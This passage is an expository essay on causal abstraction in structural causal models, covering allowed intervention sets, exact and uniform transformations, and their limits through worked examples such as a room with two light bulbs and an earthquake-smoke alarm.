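# Causal abstraction relative to a set of allowed interventions

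## Causal models and the interventions they are meant to cover

A causal model describes how some quantities depend on others, in enough detail to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of them from outside. Most systems can be modelled this way at several very different levels of detail. A litre of gas holds roughly 10²² molecules, and in principle one could write an equation for each, but in practice physicists use quantities such as temperature and pressure. A political scientist can model an election voter by voter or as a handful of voting blocs.

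Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model (the high-level model) can stand in for a detailed one (the low-level model). The two models should agree on the effects of interventions, which are changes somebody might make to the system. Working out an intervention's consequences in the detailed model and then summarising them should give the same answer as working them out directly in the coarse model. Requiring this for every conceivable intervention is usually too strict, and a coarse model that passes for a short list of interventions may fail for a longer one, so a claim that one model can replace another needs to specify which interventions it covers. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, motivate the problem with total blood cholesterol, a coarse variable that different diets raised with contradictory effects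 on heart disease.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM), often called a structural equation model, has endogenous variables, which the model explains, and exogenous variables, which represent outside factors whose values are taken as given. Each endogenous variable has one structural equation, which gives its value as a function of other endogenous variables and exogenous ones. A probability distribution over the exogenous variables completes the model.

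The equations themselves contain no chance. Fix a value for every exogenous variable (such an assignment is a *context*) and one can solve the equations, causes first and effects afterwards, to get a single value for each endogenous variable. All the randomness comes from not knowing the context. If M(u) is the solution in context u, the probability of a full state v of the endogenous variables is the total probability of the contexts that lead to it:

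P(v) = P({u : M(u) = v}).

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) considers only the simplest case, in which no variable depends on itself through a loop. Rubenstein and colleagues allow loops as long as the equations still have a unique solution with probability one, and they also allow the exogenous variables to be correlated.

Their own small example has neither complication. A room has a window and two light bulbs. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is emitting light (1) or not (0), and L records whether there is light in the room. The equations are

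B₁ = E₁, B₂ = E₂, L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃),

where E₁, E₂ and E₃ are independent tosses of a fair coin. It is natural to read E₃ as daylight coming through the window. There are eight equally likely contexts, and the room is dark in just one of them, when all three coins come up 0. So P(L=1) = 7/8.

### Hard interventions

A hard intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X by the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. It can act on several variables at once, as in do(B₁=0, B₂=0). The contexts keep their probabilities. What changes is the solution in each context, and so the probability of each state:

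P^do(X=x)(v) = P({u : M_do(X=x)(u) = v}).

An ordinary statistical model, once somebody has fixed its parameters, gives one distribution. An SCM gives a family of them, one for each intervention.

Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Observing that the room is lit raises the probability that B₁ = 1 for the first bulb from 1/2 to P(B₁=1 | L=1) = (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7. If somebody lights the room by carrying in a lantern, the light is no evidence about the bulb. The intervention do(L=1) removes the equation for L but leaves B₁ = E₁ in place, so the probability that B₁ = 1 stays at 1/2.

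### The allowed set

The usual definition of an SCM includes every hard intervention its variables permit. In the light-bulb model, an intervention can leave each of the three variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes 3³ = 27 interventions, counting the null intervention ∅ that changes nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues instead define a model with three components: the equations, the distribution over exogenous variables, and a set of interventions that need not contain all the possible ones. This set is the *allowed set*, the interventions for which the model's predictions are required to hold. Beckers and Halpern kept the allowed set and called the variables and equations without it a "basic" causal model.

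In the story about the room, nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains, but people can take the bulbs out. The allowed set is therefore {∅, do(B₁=0), do(B₂=0), do(B₁=0, B₂=0)}, which contains four of the 27 interventions.

| Intervention | What someone does | The room is dark only if | P(L=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | nothing | E₁ = E₂ = E₃ = 0 | 7/8 |
| do(B₁=0) | removes bulb 1 | E₂ = E₃ = 0 | 3/4 |
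| do(B₂=0) | removes bulb 2 | E₁ = E₃ = 0 | 3/4 |
| do(B₁=0, B₂=0) | removes both bulbs | E₃ = 0 | 1/2 |

The missing switch would force a bulb on, do(B₁=1), which is one of the 27 hard interventions but is left out of the allowed set. None of the 27 represents drawing a curtain, because a curtain would act on the daylight, which is exogenous here, and hard interventions act only on endogenous variables. To include a curtain, a modeller would first have to make daylight an endogenous variable W = E₃, rewrite the last equation as L = OR(B₁, B₂, W), and then add do(W=0) to the allowed set. The choice of variables therefore limits which interventions an allowed set can contain.

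Peters and Halpern (2021) point out in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* that an intervened model is well defined whether or not the intervention belongs to the allowed set. For example, the light-bulb equations give P(L=1) = 1 under do(B₁=1), even though the four-element set excludes that intervention. A person who proposes the model with that set does not claim that this probability is correct.

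The allowed interventions do not determine P(L=1) under do(B₁=1). Suppose a rival model has the same equations for the bulbs but has L = OR(AND(B₁, E₁), B₂, E₃), so that the first bulb lights the room only if its own coin also came up 1. This extra condition makes no difference if the bulb is left alone, because then B₁ equals E₁, or if it is removed, because then B₁ is 0. The rival therefore agrees with the original on the full joint distribution under all four allowed interventions, but under do(B₁=1) it gives P(L=1) = 7/8 instead of 1. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that access to all hard interventions lets one identify an entire causal model. This kind of ambiguity then cannot arise, which is a good part of the case for the usual definition.

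### The order on interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues also put a partial order on the allowed set. An intervention i lies below an intervention j, written i ≤ j, if j sets every variable that i sets, to the same value, and possibly others. In the room, ∅ lies below every intervention, and do(B₁=0) ≤ do(B₁=0, B₂=0). The two single removals are not comparable, since neither includes the other. do(B₁=0) and do(B₁=1) are not comparable either, because they set the same variable to different values.

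Physically, i ≤ j means that someone who has done i can go on to do j without undoing anything. For example, after removing bulb 1, one can remove bulb 2 and arrive at do(B₁=0, B₂=0). But getting from do(B₁=0) to do(B₁=1) requires putting bulb 1 back.

Peters and Halpern supply a rule for doing one intervention after another, namely that the later one overrides the earlier on any variable both of them set. In those terms i ≤ j holds exactly when doing i after j changes nothing. (The direction matters. Doing do(B₁=1) after do(B₁=0) also leaves just do(B₁=1), and yet the two conflict.)

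An allowed set can contain two interventions and still exclude doing both. If the landlord insists that at least one bulb stay in its socket, the allowed set shrinks to {∅, do(B₁=0), do(B₂=0)}. Peters and Halpern define an intervention J as available after I if I followed by J is itself allowed. Once bulb 1 is out, all four interventions are still available under the original list, but only ∅ and do(B₁=0) are available under the landlord's list, and do(B₁=0) repeats what has already been done. The equations and the probabilities in the first three rows of the table are the same in both cases.

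### Carrying a distribution upward

Coarse variables are functions of detailed ones. A *state map* τ takes each full state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model: molecular motions to a temperature, individual votes to a total. Applied to a random detailed state, it yields a random coarse state, and the distribution of that coarse state is the *push-forward* of the original distribution. To compute it, add up the probabilities of all the detailed states that τ sends to the same place:

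τ(P)(y) = P({x : τ(x) = y}).

Let N = B₁ + B₂ be the number of bulbs that are on. Two of the four bulb states, (0,1) and (1,0), both give N = 1, so their probabilities merge:

- under ∅, P(N=0) = 1/4, P(N=1) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, P(N=2) = 1/4;
- under do(B₁=0), P(N=0) = 1/2, P(N=1) = 1/2, P(N=2) = 0.

Doing this for each allowed intervention gives a collection of distributions over the coarse variables. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that this collection is not yet a coarse causal model. Each distribution is still labelled by an intervention on the bulbs, and there may be no SCM over the coarse variables whose own interventions generate the same collection.

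A model that keeps only N and L, for instance, leaves out which bulb is which. Any hard intervention on this model that has an effect fixes at least one of the two variables to a constant. After do(B₁=0), however, N is 0 or 1 with equal probability and L is 1 with probability 3/4. Neither is constant, so no hard intervention on N or L could have produced that distribution.

### Three readings of "allowed"

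So far the allowed set has come from the story about the room. In the literature, "allowed" has at least three meanings, which often apply together but don't have to.

One way to choose the allowed interventions is to include only those that somebody can physically perform. The light-bulb set is chosen this way, and Beckers and Halpern give control over variables and their values as an example of what might determine the set. The set then depends on the person as well as the system, since an electrician could perform more interventions than a tenant in the same room. Rubenstein and colleagues are less strict. They ask that interventions in a model correspond to physical changes in the world, but allow those changes to be only hypothetical.

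Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions more generally as those that "we care about for some reason or other". An intervention we care about may not be one we can perform, and vice versa. A tenant planning to have the switch repaired cares about do(B₁=1) before anyone can bring it about. The same tenant may be able to take out a single bulb but have no interest in what follows.

The allowed set can also define the scope of a model's predictions. Peters and Halpern build the set into their formal language for causal claims, where a sentence of the form "after this intervention, such-and-such holds" exists only if the intervention is allowed, so a model cannot be right or wrong about any other intervention. The generalised models they propose, which map interventions directly to outcomes and need not have equations, specify no outcome for an intervention outside the set.

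Their informal gloss, that allowed interventions are the "feasible or meaningful" ones, covers more than one of these readings. An intervention can be meaningless for reasons unrelated to anyone's powers or interests. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) consider a model with one variable for temperature in Celsius and another for the same temperature in Fahrenheit. A standard causal model allows an intervention that sets the first to 40 and the second to 95, although 40 °C is 104 °F. They add constraints to the model that rule out such combinations.

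Reading the set as a list of predictions raises a further difficulty, because do(B₁=0) is an operation on an equation, while removing a bulb is a physical act. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, call the first an intervention and the second an action. One intervention can correspond to many actions. Their example is a variable recording whether a patient had cataract surgery, which covers operations by different surgeons, at different hours, with slightly different equipment.

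Suppose the ladder blocks the window, and the room with bulb 1 removed is lit less than three quarters of the time. Either the model is wrong, or whoever climbed the ladder did something other than do(B₁=0), and a defender of the model can always claim the latter. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention, then every model that fits the undisturbed data is valid and no experiment can refute it. A list of interventions is testable only together with an independent account of which actions carry them out. Under the stricter accounts that Jørgensen and colleagues examine, a model that is valid for a small set of actions can become invalid when the set grows, and if the only "action" is to leave the system alone, every model that fits the data is valid.

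## Exact transformations: agreement on every allowed intervention

The number of bulbs that are on (N) and whether the room is lit (L) could not make up a causal model for a tenant who takes out one bulb at a time. They can for a tenant who only ever removes both bulbs together. Shrink the allowed set to {∅, do(B₁=0, B₂=0)} and take this high-level model:

N = F₁; L = 1 if N ≥ 1, and L = F₂ if N = 0,

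where F₁ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and F₂ is an independent fair coin. If nobody intervenes, N and L have the same joint distribution in this model as in the light-bulb model. Removing both bulbs leaves only the daylight, so that N = 0 and the room is lit half the time, and do(N=0) in the high-level model gives the same result. The two models agree about everything this tenant can do.

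### The definition

Rubenstein and colleagues gave this kind of agreement its general form. Let M_X be the low-level model, with allowed set I_X, and M_Y the high-level model, with allowed set I_Y. Let τ be a state map from one to the other. Then M_Y is an *exact τ-transformation* of M_X if there is an intervention map ω from I_X to I_Y such that

- τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i)) for every i in I_X;
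- ω is *surjective*, meaning that every intervention in I_Y is ω(i) for at least one i in I_X;
- ω is *order-preserving*, meaning that i ≤ j implies ω(i) ≤ ω(j).

As Beckers and Halpern explain, the equation compares two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level distribution. The first is to intervene on the low-level model and then apply τ. Removing both bulbs gives the detailed states (B₁, B₂, L) = (0,0,0) and (0,0,1) with probability 1/2 each, and τ maps these to (N, L) = (0,0) and (0,1). The second is to translate the intervention with ω and then use the high-level equations. Here ω maps the removal to do(N=0), and the high-level equations give the same distribution over (N, L).

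The whole joint distribution over the high-level variables has to match, so it is not enough to get each variable right separately. It also has to match for every member of I_X. (With almost nothing in the set, even unrelated models can pass.)

### What surjectivity does

Surjectivity ensures that if every low-level intervention corresponds to some physical act, then so does every high-level one. The equations for N and L have a solution under do(N=2), but this tenant cannot switch the bulbs on, so I_Y must exclude that intervention. A modeller can always satisfy surjectivity easily by removing from I_Y any intervention that ω does not map to.

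The map ω may send several low-level interventions to the same high-level one, which accounts for much of the simplification. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that if order-preservation also had to hold in reverse, ω would be one-to-one, and the high-level model would need as many interventions as the low-level one.

If two interventions i and j share a high-level counterpart, so that ω(i) = ω(j), the equation requires them to have exactly the same effect on the high-level variables. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because it adds LDL and HDL cholesterol, which affect heart disease in opposite ways. Suppose one diet amounts to do(LDL=160, HDL=40) and another to do(LDL=120, HDL=80). Both give a total of 200, but no single prediction for "set the total to 200" can match the effects of both diets.

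### What the order condition does

Rubenstein and colleagues regard the order condition as one of the core ideas of their paper, and they give two examples of what happens without it. Both use a low-level model with

X₁ = E₁, X₂ = E₂, X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃,

the allowed set {∅, do(X₂=0), do(X₁=0, X₂=0)}, and a state map that keeps only the sum X₁ + X₂ and X₃.

In their Example 7, E₂ = −E₁, so X₁ and X₂ cancel out when there is no intervention. The high-level model has Y₁ = F₁ and Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are distributed like E₁ and E₃, and its set of allowed interventions is {∅, do(Y₁=0)}.

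| Low-level intervention | X₁ + X₂ | X₃ | High-level intervention that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | E₃ | do(Y₁=0) |
| do(X₂=0) | E₁ | E₁ + E₃ | ∅ |
| do(X₁=0, X₂=0) | 0 | E₃ | do(Y₁=0) |

All three distributions match and the map is surjective. But the map sends the undisturbed low-level system to the high-level system under do(Y₁=0), and it sends the low-level system under do(X₂=0) to the undisturbed high-level system. This breaks the order condition, because ∅ ≤ do(X₂=0) but do(Y₁=0) does not lie below ∅.

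If both allowed sets contain ∅, then ω must send ∅ to ∅, although this is not an explicit part of the definition. Since ω is surjective, some i has ω(i) = ∅. Since ∅ ≤ i and ω preserves order, ω(∅) ≤ ∅. Only ∅ lies below ∅, so ω(∅) = ∅.

By the same reasoning, no high-level model over these two variables can be an exact transformation in Example 7 if E₁ varies and is independent of E₃. Neither the sum nor X₃ is constant under do(X₂=0), so ω could only map do(X₂=0) to ∅. Then ω(∅) would also have to be ∅, and the high-level model's single distribution under ∅ would have to match both of the first two rows of the table, which differ.

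Requiring only that ω send ∅ to ∅ is too weak a fix, as Example 8 shows. Here E₁ is always 1 and E₂ can have any distribution. The high-level model is Y₁ = 1 + F₁ and Y₂ = Y₁ + F₂, with F₁ and F₂ distributed like E₂ and E₃, and its set of allowed interventions is {∅, do(Y₁=0), do(Y₁=1)}.

| Low-level intervention | X₁ + X₂ | X₃ | High-level intervention that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 + E₂ | 1 + E₂ + E₃ | ∅ |
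| do(X₂=0) | 1 | 1 + E₃ | do(Y₁=1) |
| do(X₁=0, X₂=0) | 0 | E₃ | do(Y₁=0) |

In the low-level model, we can set X₂ to 0 and then also set X₁ to 0 without undoing the first step. In the high-level model, these steps correspond to setting Y₁ to 1 and then setting Y₁ to 0, so the second step undoes the first.

Later papers differ on whether to keep the order condition. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) still requires a surjective, order-preserving ω between fixed intervention sets. The definition of exact transformation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* has no order condition. It requires τ to reach every high-level state and lets ω be undefined for some low-level interventions. It requires ω to send ∅ to ∅ only for a stricter relation, which excludes the map in Example 7 but not the one in Example 8. How much the order condition matters depends on how people use the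 interventions. If each one starts from a fresh copy of the system, nobody performs do(X₁=0) on top of do(X₂=0), so the conflict in Example 8 doesn't arise in practice. But if a tenant takes out one bulb today and another tomorrow, the model should respect the order on interventions.

### The consistency theorem

Rubenstein and colleagues sum up what the definition delivers in a theorem on causal consistency. Take two allowed interventions with i ≤ j and write down the distributions that someone passes through by doing i and then going on to j:

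- low level: P_X^∅ → P_X^do(i) → P_X^do(j)
- high level: P_Y^∅ → P_Y^do(ω(i)) → P_Y^do(ω(j))

By the theorem, τ carries each distribution in the upper row to the one beneath it, and each step in the lower row adds to the one before without undoing it. The first claim is the equation in the definition. For the second, the last step in the lower row exists exactly when ω(i) ≤ ω(j).

They conclude that one can then reason with the high-level model alone, for example to find out how heating a gas affects its pressure without first working out how the molecules move. They also hold that statements such as "raising temperature increases pressure" have meaning only under an exact transformation. The theorem establishes that the high-level model gives the same results as the low-level one within the allowed set, but it does not establish this claim about meaning.

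Those answers do not extend to counterfactuals, which Rubenstein and colleagues leave for later work. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a case already observed. For example, suppose both bulbs were on, and we want to know whether the room would have been lit if somebody had removed them. In the low-level model, the daylight is independent of the bulbs, so the probability that the room would have been lit is 1/2.

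We can alter the high-level model for N and L so that F₂ depends on F₁. F₂ is now 1 with probability 1/2 when F₁ = 0, 3/4 when F₁ = 1, and 0 when F₁ = 2. Overall, F₂ is still 1 half the time, since 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/4 · 0 = 1/2. The distributions under ∅ and under do(N=0) are therefore the same as before, and the altered model is still an exact transformation. But in this model, if both bulbs were on, the probability that the room would have been lit without them is 0. Exactness depends only on how often each outcome occurs under each intervention, not on how the outcome in a single context changes from one intervention to another. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* includes a separate, stricter relation that also requires agreement on counterfactual questions.

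### Composing transformations

Exact transformations can be chained. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if M_Y is an exact transformation of M_X, and M_Z is an exact transformation of M_Y, then M_Z is an exact transformation of M_X. The state map from M_X to M_Z applies the two state maps in turn, and the intervention map is built the same way. A large simplification can therefore be split into small steps, each proved exact separately.

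But the middle model must have the same allowed set in both steps. Suppose somebody simplifies the model of N and L further by replacing N with a variable that records only whether any bulb is on, and checks the new model for ∅, do(N=0) and do(N=2). This second step starts from a larger allowed set than the first step reached, because none of the tenant's interventions corresponds to do(N=2). The result applies only if the second step leaves out do(N=2) and its counterpart.

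### Averages

The main example of moving from many variables to a few is a theorem about averages. The low-level model has causes W₁, …, Wₙ and effects Z₁, …, Zₘ, with

W_j = E_j, Z_i = A_i1·W₁ + … + A_in·Wₙ + F_i.

The exogenous variables can have any joint distribution. The theorem assumes that every column of the matrix A has the same sum, a, so adding one unit to any cause raises the total of the effects by a. The state map keeps the mean Ŵ of the causes and the mean Ẑ of the effects.

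Take n = m = 2 and A = [[1,3],[2,0]], so that Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ + F₁ and Z₂ = 2W₁ + F₂. The columns sum to 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 0 = 3, which gives a = 3. With F₁ = F₂ = 0:

| Intervention on W | Ŵ | (Z₁, Z₂) | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(W=(1,1)) | 1 | (4, 2) | 3 |
| do(W=(2,0)) | 1 | (2, 4) | 3 |
| do(W=(0,2)) | 1 | (6, 0) | 3 |

The individual effects differ from row to row, but their mean is the same in every row, so all three interventions can share the counterpart do(Ŵ=1). Noise adds (F₁ + F₂)/2 to Ẑ in every row and does not affect the agreement.

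The column condition is needed. If the 0 in the matrix were 1, the columns would sum to 3 and 4. Then do(W=(1,1)) would give Z = (4,3), with mean 3.5, while do(W=(2,0)) would still give (2,4), with mean 3. Both interventions correspond to do(Ŵ=1), so one prediction cannot match both means, as in the cholesterol example.

The high-level equation follows from adding up the columns:

Ẑ = (1/m) Σ_j (Σ_i A_ij) W_j + F̂ = (a/m) Σ_j W_j + F̂ = (an/m) Ŵ + F̂,

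where F̂ is the mean of the F_i. In the example the coefficient is 3 · 2/2 = 3, as the table requires. Beckers and Halpern give it as an/m. The theorem as Rubenstein and colleagues printed it has a/m, which would predict Ẑ = 1.5 in every row and would be right only if Ŵ stood for the sum of the causes instead of their mean. Their proof also describes ω as an order embedding, a kind of map that has to be one-to-one, although do(W=(1,1)) and do(W=(2,0)) have the same image. Neither slip affects the result.

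The allowed set for this theorem is {∅, do(W=w), do(Z=z), do(W=w, Z=z)}, for all vectors w and z. Every nonempty intervention in it fixes all of W, all of Z, or both, so the set excludes setting W₁ while leaving W₂ to its own equation. In the high-level model, one can set either mean, or both, to any value.

Beckers and Halpern describe an aggregation that doesn't need linear equations because so few interventions are allowed. Ninety-nine voters decide on a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the overall count with a variable for whether the proposition passed. Only interventions on the advertisements are allowed, and the advertisements are the same in both models, so ω maps each intervention to itself. Beckers and Halpern consider it critical to exclude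 interventions on single voters, since it is unclear which high-level intervention would correspond to making one person vote yes.

### Leaving variables out

Two further theorems of Rubenstein and colleagues concern models that simply omit some of the variables.

If a variable has no effect on any other, dropping it gives an exact transformation. This is a theorem, and it holds for any allowed set. The intervention map deletes the dropped variable from each intervention. In the light-bulb model, L affects neither bulb, so a model of the two bulbs alone is an exact transformation. If the allowed set includes lighting the room with the lantern, do(L=1), the map sends that intervention to ∅ because it doesn't affect the bulbs. Likewise, the map sends do(B₁=0, L=1) to do(B₁=0).

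In a model without loops, one can also drop a variable that no allowed intervention touches by substituting its equation into the equations of the variables that depend on it. The map ω is then the identity. In the version of the room where daylight is an endogenous variable, W = E₃ and L = OR(B₁, B₂, W). Without curtains, no allowed intervention sets W, and substituting E₃ for W gives back the original three-variable model. If the allowed set includes drawing a curtain, do(W=0), the theorem no longer applies, and in this case exactness also fails. Drawing the curtain lowers P(L=1) from 7/8 to 3/4 without making B₁, B₂ or L constant, which no hard intervention on those three variables can do.

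If daylight also lit the hallway, the equations for both rooms would now contain E₃. Dropping a common cause in this way generally leaves its effects with correlated exogenous variables. The theorem would therefore fail under the more usual definition of a structural causal model, which requires exogenous variables to be independent.

The two theorems can be combined and applied repeatedly, which explains why it can be legitimate to study only part of a system. A modeller can ignore downstream effects, absorb intermediate steps into a single equation and treat causes further upstream as noise, as long as no allowed intervention acts on the intermediate steps or the upstream causes.

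### Equilibria

The last theorem concerns a process in which each new state is a linear function of the old one plus noise, X_{t+1} = A·X_t + E, with the same draw of E at every step. The matrix A must be a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor, so the process converges. The state map takes the entire history to its limit.

For a small example, let each of two quantities move to half the other's current value plus 1:

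X¹_{t+1} = ½X²_t + 1, X²_{t+1} = ½X¹_t + 1.

Starting from (0,0), the process moves through (1,1), (1.5,1.5) and (1.75,1.75) towards (2,2). The high-level model has the equations Y¹ = ½Y² + 1 and Y² = ½Y¹ + 1, whose solution is (2,2). Holding X¹ at 6 throughout makes X² settle at ½ · 6 + 1 = 4, and do(Y¹=6) also gives Y² = 4 in the high-level model.

In the high-level model, Y¹ and Y² depend on each other, but the low-level process has no loop because influence runs only from one time step to the next. Rubenstein and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of causal models with loops, which otherwise seem to require each variable to be determined before the other.

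An allowed intervention in this theorem must hold a variable at the same value at all times. Rubenstein and colleagues remark that in each of these examples, the transformation would not be exact if the set of allowed interventions were larger. This is right for averages and for variables that nobody intervenes on, but too broad for variables without effects, because the theorem about those variables already covers every set of hard interventions.

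For equilibria, whether the transformation stays exact when interventions are added depends on which ones are added. Setting X¹ to 10 at a single time step causes a disturbance that fades, so ω could map that intervention to ∅ and the transformation would remain exact. Setting X¹ to 6 at every second step makes the process alternate forever between two states, so there is no limit for τ to return.

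### Fixing the intervention map in advance

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapted the definition to the study of neural networks. A network's computation is deterministic, so they leave probability out and compare solutions instead. Writing Solve(M) for the set of full states that satisfy all of a model's equations, they require

τ(Solve(M_i)) = Solve(M*_ω(i))

for every intervention i on which ω is defined, where M_i is the low-level model after i and M*_ω(i) is the high-level model after ω(i). As before, ω has to be surjective and order-preserving. It may be undefined for some low-level interventions, so its domain now plays the part of the allowed set. The interventions can also be more general than hard ones, and may edit an equation instead of replacing it by a constant, as long as they combine in the way hard interventions do: the order makes no difference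 for different variables, and a later intervention on the same variable cancels an earlier one.

The original definition requires only that some suitable ω exist. Geiger and colleagues instead define when a particular pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation, and they consider the difference "inessential". That is nearly right mathematically. Once τ and the two models are given, each low-level intervention produces a definite result at the high level, and if no two high-level interventions have the same result, at most one ω can match every low-level intervention to a high-level one with the same result.

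The two versions differ more in what it takes to refute a claim. Naming the pair beforehand specifies which operation on the network counts as setting which high-level variable, so one mismatch refutes the claim. Refuting the original version requires showing that no ω would work, as in the argument above about Example 7.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that any one-to-one redescription of a model is an exact transformation of it, given a suitable ω. For example, the two bulbs can be described by B₁ and a variable D that is 1 when the bulbs differ. This loses no information, so the new model is no coarser than the old one. The intervention do(D=0) corresponds to making the second bulb copy the first, which is not a hard intervention on either bulb. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues from such cases that the same system can be divided into different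 variables, depending on which operations one treats as basic.

D also does not belong to either bulb alone. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exactness guarantees that two models agree under corresponding interventions but does not establish where in the low-level model each high-level variable is represented.

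## When too few interventions are allowed, and how the variables can fix the set

Exactness guarantees very little when the allowed set is small. Suppose the three coins in the light-bulb model are certain to come up 0, so both bulbs are off and the room is dark. Suppose any other causal model, say of an election, also has a certain context, so it always produces the same result. If only the null intervention ∅ is allowed on each model, and τ maps every state of the room to that election result, then the push-forward and the election model both give that result probability 1. The election model is therefore an exact transformation of the light-bulb model. The light-bulb model is also an exact transformation of the election model, under a state map that sends every state of the election to the dark room.

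Beckers and Halpern give this construction for two arbitrary models and conclude that exact transformations do not capture the essence of abstraction. They attribute the problem to high-level contexts that lead only to states with probability zero under every allowed intervention, because the high-level equations can do anything in those contexts. When few interventions are allowed, or few contexts have positive probability, hardly anything constrains the high-level model.

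### A lost causal link

Special probabilities can cause trouble even when the allowed set is fairly large. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes an alarm A that responds to earthquakes (E) and smoke (S). A equals OR(E, S), but is flipped when a noise variable U_A is 1. E, S and U_A are independent fair coins. The high-level model merges E and S into one variable, D = OR(E, S), for "some disaster", and keeps the alarm as A_H.

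Xia and Bareinboim compare two high-level models in which the disaster variable D is 1 with probability 3/4. In the first, the alarm variable A_H equals D unless noise flips it. In the second, A_H is a fair coin flip, independent of D. The allowed interventions can set E and S together to any values, set either one alone to 1, and set the alarm, alone or in combination with these. Both models are exact transformations for the whole allowed set, although the second has no link from disaster to alarm.

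The second model passes because a fair coin determines whether the alarm is flipped, so the alarm rings half the time whatever values E and S take. If the flip had probability 0.1, the alarm would ring 90% of the time after do(E=1, S=0) and 10% of the time after do(E=0, S=0), and the second model would fail. With a fair coin, the model predicts the frequencies correctly and is wrong only about what the alarm would do in a given context.

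When only ∅ is allowed, the state map can also be nonsense. All eight states of (E, S, A) are equally likely, and the four high-level states (D, A_H) have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Any state map that sends three, three, one and one of the eight states to these four, respectively, qualifies, and there are 1,120 such maps. One of Xia and Bareinboim's examples sets D = OR(NOT E, A) and A_H = S, so the high-level "alarm" variable actually represents smoke.

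### Requiring agreement for every distribution

Beckers and Halpern's first repair rules out exact transformations that hold only because of a convenient choice of probabilities. For given τ and ω, the high-level model M_H is a *uniform transformation* of the low-level model M_L if, for every distribution over low-level contexts, there is a distribution over high-level contexts that makes M_H an exact transformation of M_L.

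They show that this amounts to a condition without any probabilities. Write M(u, i) for the solution of a model in context u after intervention i. There must be a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. The same high-level context has to work for all the interventions.

If such a map exists, pushing any low-level distribution through it gives the high-level distribution we need. For the converse, we put all the probability on a single low-level context u. Each allowed intervention then has one certain outcome, so the high-level contexts that produce the matching outcome have total probability 1. If the allowed set is countable, at least one high-level context produces the matching outcome for every allowed intervention, and τ_U can send u to that context.

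The model of N (the number of bulbs that are on) and L (whether the room is lit) passes if τ_U(e₁, e₂, e₃) = (e₁+e₂, e₃). Loading the coins would change the probabilities of F₁ and F₂ but not the equations. Xia and Bareinboim further assume that the high-level distribution is the push-forward of the low-level one through τ_U. Because e₁+e₂ and e₃ are independent, this assumption excludes the altered version of the model in which F₂ depended on F₁ and a counterfactual came out wrong.

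Uniformity also reveals the lost link. In a context where the noise does not flip the alarm, the alarm is silent after do(E=0, S=0) and rings after do(E=1, S=0). In the second high-level model, A_H depends only on the context, which must be the same in both cases, so A_H cannot match both outcomes. The first model satisfies uniformity, with τ_U(u_E, u_S, u_A) = (OR(u_E, u_S), u_A).

Uniformity does not help when ∅ is the only allowed intervention. By Beckers and Halpern's own theorem, their pair of unrelated models passes the test, although they claim it fails. The state map sends every state of the room to the same election result, so τ_U can send every context of the room to the one context that produces that result. The map that computes the alarm's value from the smoke's also passes.

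### Two models that transform into each other

Beckers and Halpern find a further problem in the free choice of ω. Their example has two models with the same two binary variables.

| Model | Equations | Allowed interventions | Resulting (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁ | do(X₁=0) | (0, 0) |
| | | do(X₁=1) | (1, 1) |
| M₂ | X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂ | do(X₁=0, X₂=0) | (0, 0) |
| | | do(X₁=1, X₂=1) | (1, 1) |

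In M₁, X₁ causes X₂, and in M₂ the two variables are independent. Let τ be the identity, and let ω match do(X₁=0) with do(X₁=0, X₂=0) and do(X₁=1) with do(X₁=1, X₂=1). The outcomes agree in every context, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern object that an abstraction should be a higher-level description than the original, and two different models cannot each be higher-level than the other.

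They also grant that if we attend only to these allowed interventions, "there is in fact no problem", since the two models work the same way under them. Someone who uses M₁ to predict the results of setting both variables in M₂ will never make a wrong prediction. But the arrow from X₁ to X₂ in M₁ then reflects only the fact that the experimenter always sets the two variables to the same value, and a reader who took the arrow for a fact about the system would be mistaken.

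(Neither set contains ∅. Adding it to both breaks only one of the two transformations. M₂ can reproduce the undisturbed behaviour of M₁, if its two exogenous variables always agree, but M₁ can never produce the state (0, 1).)

A second example concerns the state map τ. It adds a variable X* to the light-bulb model that affects all the others. When X* = 1 the room works as before, and when X* = 0 the equations can be anything. τ sends each state of the old model to the same state with X* = 1, and the allowed set stays the same. The enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though it is more detailed and describes behaviour that has no counterpart in the original. Beckers and Halpern exclude such cases by requiring τ, like ω, to be surjective. This requirement also rules out the election and dark room examples.

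### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

If τ is the identity, it seems that do(X₁=0) should translate to itself. Beckers and Halpern generalise this idea into a rule that computes the translation ω from τ, and they call the result ω_τ.

Start with a low-level intervention do(X=x), where X may be several variables. Collect all the low-level states in which X has the value x, and apply τ to each of them. If the resulting set consists of exactly those high-level states in which some variables Y have the value y, then

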